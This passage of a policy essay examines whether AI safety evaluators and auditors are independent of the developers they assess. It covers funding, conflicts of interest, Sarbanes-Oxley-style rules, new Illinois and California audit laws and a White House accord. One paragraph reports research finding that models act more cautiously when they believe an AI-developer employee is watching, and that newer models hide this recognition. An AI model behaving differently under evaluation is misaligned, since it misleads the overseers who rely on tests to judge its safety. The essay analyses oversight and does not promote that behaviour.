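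The access to models and training records looks substantial, especially for Apollo, which can query unfinished versions of a model and see the rewards it received in training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of feasibility, security or intellectual property, but agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step. OpenAI's point about standards is weaker, because the open letter had set out minimum conditions two months earlier and Anthropic had already shown that a developer could let staff speak to evaluators as colleagues. Most people would not call access employee-like if it let evaluators speak only to listed colleagues, on agreed topics, for four months.

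Anthropic's agreement is closer to the promise its chief executive made, but its terms also depend on the company's goodwill. Both companies chose their evaluators, which worried experts whom Reuters consulted.

### Where the money comes from

METR is funded by donations. In 2024 it received support through the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The companies it has worked with, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, give it access to their models and free tokens, the units by which developers measure model use. The tokens are worth money, but an evaluator can't test a model without them.

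Apollo Research, by contrast, wants evaluators to grow into an industry like other inspection trades. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* explains that, until something better exists, Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price. Apollo also refuses work whose payment depends on the outcome. That rule is necessary but not enough, because an audit firm's fee doesn't depend on its opinion either, and the firm still feels pressure to please a client it wants to keep next year.

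Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund, starting with members of the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association. This resembles the central pool that paid Gujarat's auditors, but the plants there did not choose their auditors. If developers still chose their evaluators, the evaluators would still have a reason to please them.

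### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Joe Bak-Coleman, who studies the AI industry's links to academic research, doubts that evaluators are independent even when developers don't pay them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a network in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose concerns include the risk that AI could end civilisation. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who heads the standards group Guidelight and previously worked for OpenAI and for a charity in the same movement. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if a charity with similar links to Shell and BP paid environmental inspectors.

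He judges the evaluators by METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of a conflict of interest. This is close to the SEC's reasonable-investor test. He built his chart of the connections with a lot of help from AI and invites corrections, so its details need checking, but the general pattern doesn't depend on any one link.

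People involved in the forum responded by sending Bak-Coleman the AEF-1 standard. He replied in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), arguing that the standard has serious gaps. One question on its checklist is whether evaluation staff work for the developer or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation, which misses someone who left last month, recently finished a consulting contract or has a job offer. Scientific journals usually look back further. PNAS, for example, counts interests from the previous 48 months.

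According to Bak-Coleman, one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during a November 2026 assessment of the company, but METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. That was correct because the evaluator did not yet work there. Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from the disclosures that accompany METR's assessment, so METR appears to have told its readers more than AEF-1 required. He also says that a researcher who left OpenAI for METR helped with a report evaluating OpenAI, and that his former job was left out of the AEF-1 checklist.

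He also objects that AEF-1 does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. His example is Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested in 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI, which Goodfire is assessing, had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Anthropic's possible stake and OpenAI's reported interest in a purchase point in opposite directions, which is not reassuring.

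Bak-Coleman expects supporters to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He thinks this misses the point, because he is criticising the structure and how it looks to the public. Another, practical reply is that people who know how frontier models are trained usually learned it at a developer, and the FAA's difficulties with MCAS show what happens when inspectors know too little to ask the right questions. That is a good reason to let former employees work as evaluators, but it doesn't justify leaving their former jobs off a checklist.

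The argument about donors is less clear-cut than the oil comparison suggests. A donor with shares in Anthropic gains from a mild report, but a donor who fears that AI will kill everyone may prefer an alarming one, and some donors may have both motives. Outsiders can't tell how much either motive affects an evaluator, so evaluators should at least name their large donors and the stakes those donors hold in AI companies. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 lets donors' stakes go undisclosed.

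### What an unpaid evaluator can still lose

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still needs the developer's permission to work inside it, and Bak-Coleman lists future access among the levers that AEF-1 cannot address. The earlier formula for an auditor's silence also applies to access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a non-profit receives $40 million a year in donations and would lose $10 million of that if a certain developer shut it out. If a harsh report makes exclusion 20 percentage points more likely, the report costs the non-profit an average of $2 million a year. If all its donors would leave on learning that it had softened a report, softening is the better financial choice whenever the chance of exposure is below 2/40, or 5%. This is the same threshold as in the invented audit firm example, even though the audit firm was paid by its client.

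So far METR's record counts against this worry. In May 2026 it said publicly that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access than any other evaluator. But one case reveals little about evaluators that developers never invited back. A developer can also tolerate criticism of its reasoning more easily than a finding that would delay its next model.

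Career ties can also remain when the evaluator takes no fee, as the job talks during METR's assessment show. Evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff may also grow fond of the people whose work they judge. But sharing an office helps evaluators learn how things really work, and rotating them would lose some of that knowledge.

An embedded evaluator may also check its own work. If METR finds a hole in a monitoring system and the developer patches it on METR's advice, METR will partly be assessing its own recommendation when it next reviews the system. This problem is milder than Andersen's because METR earns nothing from the repair, but a second evaluator would be better placed to test the patch. The open letter's condition that developers embed several organisations would make that possible.

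Control of information is the strongest remaining tie. Even METR at Anthropic cannot see details of model architecture, and a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that information developers regard as valuable property can also bear on a model's risks. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer grant any further access an evaluator requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should then share. They also warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels evaluators can't observe, which no contract can fully prevent.

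Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may already request an outside review of the company's risk reports, so someone other than management could choose the reviewer. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report, and thinks it should request one next time.

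## Sarbanes–Oxley's rules applied to AI safety approvals

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act governs audits of the accounts of companies that file reports with the SEC, not decisions to release AI models. Google and Meta are listed, so the firms that audit their accounts must follow the Act's independence rules, but the Act does not require anyone to approve a model. If a listed developer lied to investors about a model's safety, section 806 might protect an employee who reported the lie as fraud, but the approval itself would still fall outside the Act. Its rules can therefore apply to AI safety approvals only if developers adopt them or lawmakers copy them.

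### One release under six rules

Suppose a developer releases a new model every four months and calls the next one Heron. Ruth, the developer's head of safety, must approve the release. An outside evaluator, which gets $6 million of its $30 million annual income from the developer, also assesses Heron.

If the ban on side work applied, the evaluator could not design Heron's safeguards or help train it. Goodfire, which helps OpenAI debug its training runs, would have to choose between that work and assessing OpenAI's safety. The developer would lose some advice, but the evaluator could still point out a flaw in a monitoring system and leave someone else to fix it, as auditors tell clients about errors in their books.

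Ruth can't comply, because she works only for the company she judges. The developer could still follow the principle by having her approve only safeguards that she and her team did not design. That would require a second safety team, which a large developer can afford. This arrangement should catch more honest mistakes but would do little against pressure, since both teams work for the same chief executive.

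Advance approval would require a committee of independent directors to agree to everything the developer bought from the evaluator, so an executive could not quietly award a $2 million consulting contract after a lenient report. The rule would also have to cover favours to evaluators that take no fee, such as computing credit and access to unreleased models. For Ruth, the nearest equivalent would be requiring the committee to approve her bonus, her share grants and any change in her duties. This would take directors only a few hours a year, but it would help only if they sometimes refused.

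Rotation has to allow for how often AI developers release models. A lead audit partner approves five sets of annual accounts before she must leave. The evaluator's lead would assess 15 models in five years, and would finish five in only 20 months. The evaluator could comply by moving its leads between developers, and a lead on her last model for a developer would have less reason to please it. But her replacement would have to learn the developer's systems, and if that took a year, three models would come out in the meantime. Rotating Ruth could make matters worse, because the managers whose release she might have refused would choose her next job in the company.

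A cooling-off period cannot apply to Ruth, who already works for the developer, though the company could bar anyone who ran its commercial side in the past year from her post. The evaluator's staff could comply, but they would lose income. Suppose one of them earns $250,000 and the developer offers her $1 million. Waiting a year would cost her $750,000. If she expects such salaries to last only five years, that is a fifth of what she would gain by moving, compared with about 7% for an accountant with a long career ahead. A rule that strict would protect assessments, but it might also deter people from becoming evaluators.

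Having a board committee hire and pay the approver would do the most to reduce Ruth's incentive to approve Heron. Suppose she holds the $4 million in shares from the earlier example, which would lose 2% of their value if she blocked Heron and all of it after a disaster. Suppose also that if she blocks Heron, there is a 30% chance that the chief executive dismisses her from a job worth $1.5 million more to her than her next best option. Blocking then costs her $530,000 on average, so she gains by approving whenever the chance of a disaster is below about 13%. If only the committee could dismiss her, and the risk of dismissal fell to 5%, that threshold would fall to about 4%. About half of the remaining cost of blocking would come from the fall in the value of her shares.

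The committee would need members who understand safety tests and can meet at short notice, because a release might have to wait for them. It would be easier to arrange for the committee to also have the power to hire and dismiss the outside evaluator, instead of the staff being assessed.

If six developers each released three models a year, an inspecting body like the PCAOB would have only 18 approvals to inspect. Inspectors would do about four re-checks a year if they repeated a fifth of the assessments without warning, the share that engineering colleges re-checked in Gujarat. They could also read Ruth's working papers, as the FAA can inspect the records of Boeing's unit. These inspections would raise the chance of exposure for both Ruth and the evaluator at little cost to the industry. But if one of the 18 approvals was bad, four random re-checks would have only a 22% chance of including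 it. The inspectors would also come from the same small group of experts, and the leak to KPMG shows the risk of using inspectors who hope to work for those they inspect.

### Where the comparison with accounting fails

Ruth has no equivalent of accounting standards to apply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that there is no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of criteria for auditing the most advanced models. Ruth and the evaluator could therefore disagree about Heron without either of them breaking a rule, and the developer could dismiss an unfavourable report as a difference of method.

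Few people are qualified to audit AI systems, and many of them own shares in developers. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because auditors can't audit a role that none of them understands. Suppose 300 people in the world could lead an audit of Heron. If 100 of them own shares in its developer, another 60 have worked there in the past year and 90 of the rest work for its competitors, only 50 are left. Financial audit firms also lose staff to clients, but they can train thousands of graduates to replace them.

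A bad safety approval also puts different people at risk than a false audit does. Section 301 relies on directors who represent shareholders, who bear much of the cost of a false audit. If Heron helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would own no shares in the developer and would never have heard of the approval. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so a committee that served them faithfully might still approve a release that was bad for everyone else. Giving Ruth a better employer does not solve this unless someone on the committee, or above it, has a duty to the public.

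Models also change faster than auditors can review them. Suppose the developer releases a model in January 2029, an auditor finishes its review of that year in February 2030, and the developer publishes the review in March. Readers see the findings on the January model 14 months after its release, when three newer models are already out. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each conclusion should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and lapse automatically when those conditions change. This is sensible, but a developer that updates its models every few weeks would often have no valid conclusion.

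Unlike boxes in a warehouse, a model may behave differently when an auditor is present. Researchers at Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied who the model thought it was talking to. According to Krywko, its answers tended to be more cautious when it believed the user worked for an AI developer. The effects were small on average, but an embedded evaluator who tests Heron through an employee's account may see a slightly better-behaved model than the public will get. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they recognised the user, but newer ones do not, which makes the effect harder to detect.

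### What laws and agreements demand

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from January 1, 2028. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the only AI law in the US with such a requirement.

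The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. If Anthropic still owns a stake in Goodfire, Goodfire could audit OpenAI but not Anthropic. The ban seems to apply to the auditing organisation and not to individual team members, whose conflicts of interest the audit report only has to disclose.

The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's main section, which requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe, and because the developer writes the framework, a company with lax rules could pass. But the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given the senior staff in charge of them real power. An auditor who took this seriously would ask who can dismiss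 Ruth and whether anyone has overruled her. That could make this requirement the Act's most useful provision for in-house approvers.

The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer publishes a copy within 30 days. The developer may first remove trade secrets and details that affect security if it describes what kind of material it removed and why. The state also receives the edited copy. DLA Piper points out that no Illinois body has an explicit right to the full version. Officials could therefore be in the same position as the FAA's Boeing office, which supervised MCAS without an accurate description of it.

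A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who approves a bad record, and it gives the public no right to sue. This keeps the auditor's loss on exposure (L in the earlier formula) small unless other laws or lost business raise it. Like California's 2025 Act, the Illinois Act protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or a superior, but it does not mention reports to the auditor.

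In September 2026, California passed two laws that set up a system of auditors but don't require anyone to use them for safety approvals. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 1, 2028, to begin selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Under an early version of the bill, if a certified model caused injury, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators dropped this provision, which removed developers' main commercial reason to seek certification but also gave them less reason to shop for a lenient certifier.

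The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only auditors on the register may carry out AI audits that state law requires. The law's independence rules, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces, are closer to Sarbanes–Oxley's than the Illinois rules are. Auditors may not assess systems they helped to design or negotiate for a job with the audited company during the audit. The job talks that Bak-Coleman described at METR would be illegal in an audit covered by this law.

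| Sarbanes–Oxley rule | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on side work | Only if it creates a financial interest | Auditors may not assess their own work | None |
| Advance approval of services | None | None | None |
| Rotation | None | None | None |
| Cooling-off period | None | 12 months for people who did relevant work at the developer; none for auditors who join it | None |
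| Board committee hires the auditor | None | None | The committee receives the auditor's reports |
| Inspecting body | None | A state agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register | None |

An earlier version of AB 1405 also barred auditors from joining the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets them start negotiating a job the day after the audit ends, so an auditor can be lenient in the hope of an offer as long as nobody mentions one before then. Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards.

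According to a 2025 analysis for the California Legislature, the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechCA called an earlier version premature because it would impose audits before comprehensive standards and qualified auditors existed. Their objection was reasonable, and the 2029 start date partly addresses it.

New York's RAISE Act and California's 2025 Act require large developers only to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this a self-described policy commitment, not an audit mandate. A developer could truthfully write that it seldom uses third parties. New York's law also has no whistleblower protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI,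 which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists situations in which they need an independent assessment, according to Tech Policy Press.

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments in four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet to write the standards themselves.

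The accord comes closest to Sarbanes–Oxley in its board committee, which must oversee the work and receive reports directly from the outside auditors. That would have helped at Enron, where Andersen's partners kept their doubts from the directors. But the committee doesn't have to hire the auditors, so managers can still choose who examines their controls. The signatories concede that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

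### Private auditors with deeper access

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both firms and non-profits, to examine whole companies instead of single models. The audits would cover how a developer uses its models internally, which is where the Hugging Face attack began. Their best argument is that much of the relevant information should stay secret, so the public needs someone who can see it and report a conclusion. Private auditors would also mean that governments don't have to employ all the experts themselves.

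Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much checking an opinion is based on. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out any serious deception, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, for developers in general, and the second level for the leading companies soon.

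Brundage and colleagues propose that nobody who directly owns a company's shares should lead an audit of it, though other members of the team would only have to disclose theirs. They don't propose a complete ban because excluding every expert who holds shares might leave too few auditors, and former employees of a private company often can't sell at short notice. Where a long cooling-off period would rule out too many people, they would let recent former employees work on a narrow technical part of the audit without leading it.

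A lead with no shares could therefore sign a report that shareholders had written. Brundage and colleagues recognise this risk, and think having to sign personally would make leads less willing to do this. The ban also covers only shares in the company under audit. A lead who owned shares in a competitor would have to disclose them, but she could still profit from a harsh report on Heron.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid depending on any single client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, and Heron's evaluator is already at 20%. An evaluator whose only clients were six developers of the most advanced models, each paying the same, would get almost 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit for AI may have to be higher, or that auditors may need other kinds of client.

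The plan's main weakness is that the developer could still choose and pay its auditor. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that letting companies choose their own auditors had caused recurring problems in other industries, and called for progress on alternatives by the end of the year. That November, Anthropic and OpenAI were still choosing their own evaluators. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to the paper, and all three organisations would probably gain from compulsory audits. That doesn't make the paper's proposals wrong, and some of them would restrict these organisations.

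A body like the PCAOB, which Brundage and colleagues also recommend, could set auditing standards and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. Illinois and California have each built part of one. Illinois's Act makes large developers pay a share of the cost of running it, as listed companies do for the PCAOB, but gives the state no power over auditors. California can remove auditors from its register, but is funding the register with fees from the auditors.

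### Changing who chooses and who pays

Tech Policy Press proposes a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would choose assessors as well as pay them, much as the Gujarat trial did. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or between $10 million and $50 million for the leading companies in 2025. The non-profit would rotate assessors who worked with a single developer.

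But a single fund would create a new dependence. An evaluator with six clients could survive losing one, but an evaluator that upset the fund could lose all its income. The fund would have to be more independent than any audit committee, yet the developers would finance it and their industry association would launch it. A developer that disliked its evaluators could also stop paying, unless the law made contributions compulsory. Because a developer that rents its computers has little capital spending, a share of revenue might be a fairer basis for contributions.

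A public body could assign the evaluator instead. California's agency will already choose qualified organisations under SB 813, and it could assign one to each developer at random. Heron's evaluator would then have no contract to lose, and Heron could not look for a more lenient one. Korea's regulator assigns auditors to listed companies, though not at random, and early evidence on this system is favourable but disputed.

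There are so few evaluators that the agency may have little choice about whom to assign. Suppose five organisations qualify. If two have worked for the developer's competitors and two know nothing about biological weapons, the agency has one candidate for Heron. Developers would also have to show their secrets to an organisation they had not chosen and might not trust. Letting the developer reject one name from a list would ease this problem once the list is long enough. Until then, the state could assign a small second team to repeat part of the work of the evaluator the developer chose. This would need fewer people and would provide the re-check that made dishonesty risky in Gujarat.

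Government testers would have no fee to lose, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons that no private evaluator may see. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the US government to examine advanced models before release. *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that the signed order gives officials 30 days for this, down from 90 in a draft. One consultant told the outlet that Trump had put off signing the stricter version after the industry objected. The government then kept its rulebook private, which displeased smaller developers (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

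The main worry about relying on governments is that an official may have no ties to a developer but still work for politicians who want the country's AI companies to win. The FAA's specialists didn't work for Boeing, but their managers sometimes overruled them in its favour. If officials test Heron against secret rules and publish nothing, the public can't tell whether they were strict. A government could limit the problem by publishing its testers' conclusions with the sensitive parts removed, and by letting testers record their disagreement when managers overrule them.

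If a regulator deputised company staff, as the FAA does, Ruth would keep her job but get her authority from the regulator. She could refuse to approve Heron in the regulator's name and would have a right to speak to its specialists, and the company could not take her authority away. She would know far more about Heron than anyone the regulator could send. A developer might accept this more readily than an outsider working in its offices, since its secrets would stay with its own employees.

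Delegation needs a competent regulator. The FAA had detailed rules and decades of experience, and its Boeing office still did not know how powerful MCAS had become. No US regulator has comparable rules for AI models. Ruth would have a government title but would still be applying the company's own framework, so the public might trust her approval more even though it was no better.

A narrower version could work sooner. The regulator, not the developer, could appoint a few named safety employees, as the FAA used to appoint individual engineers. They would have the power to halt a training run. Unlike Boeing's representatives, they would have to report their concerns, including every halt and every later change to the safeguards involved. The developer could resume the run only with the consent of an outside evaluator it did not choose.
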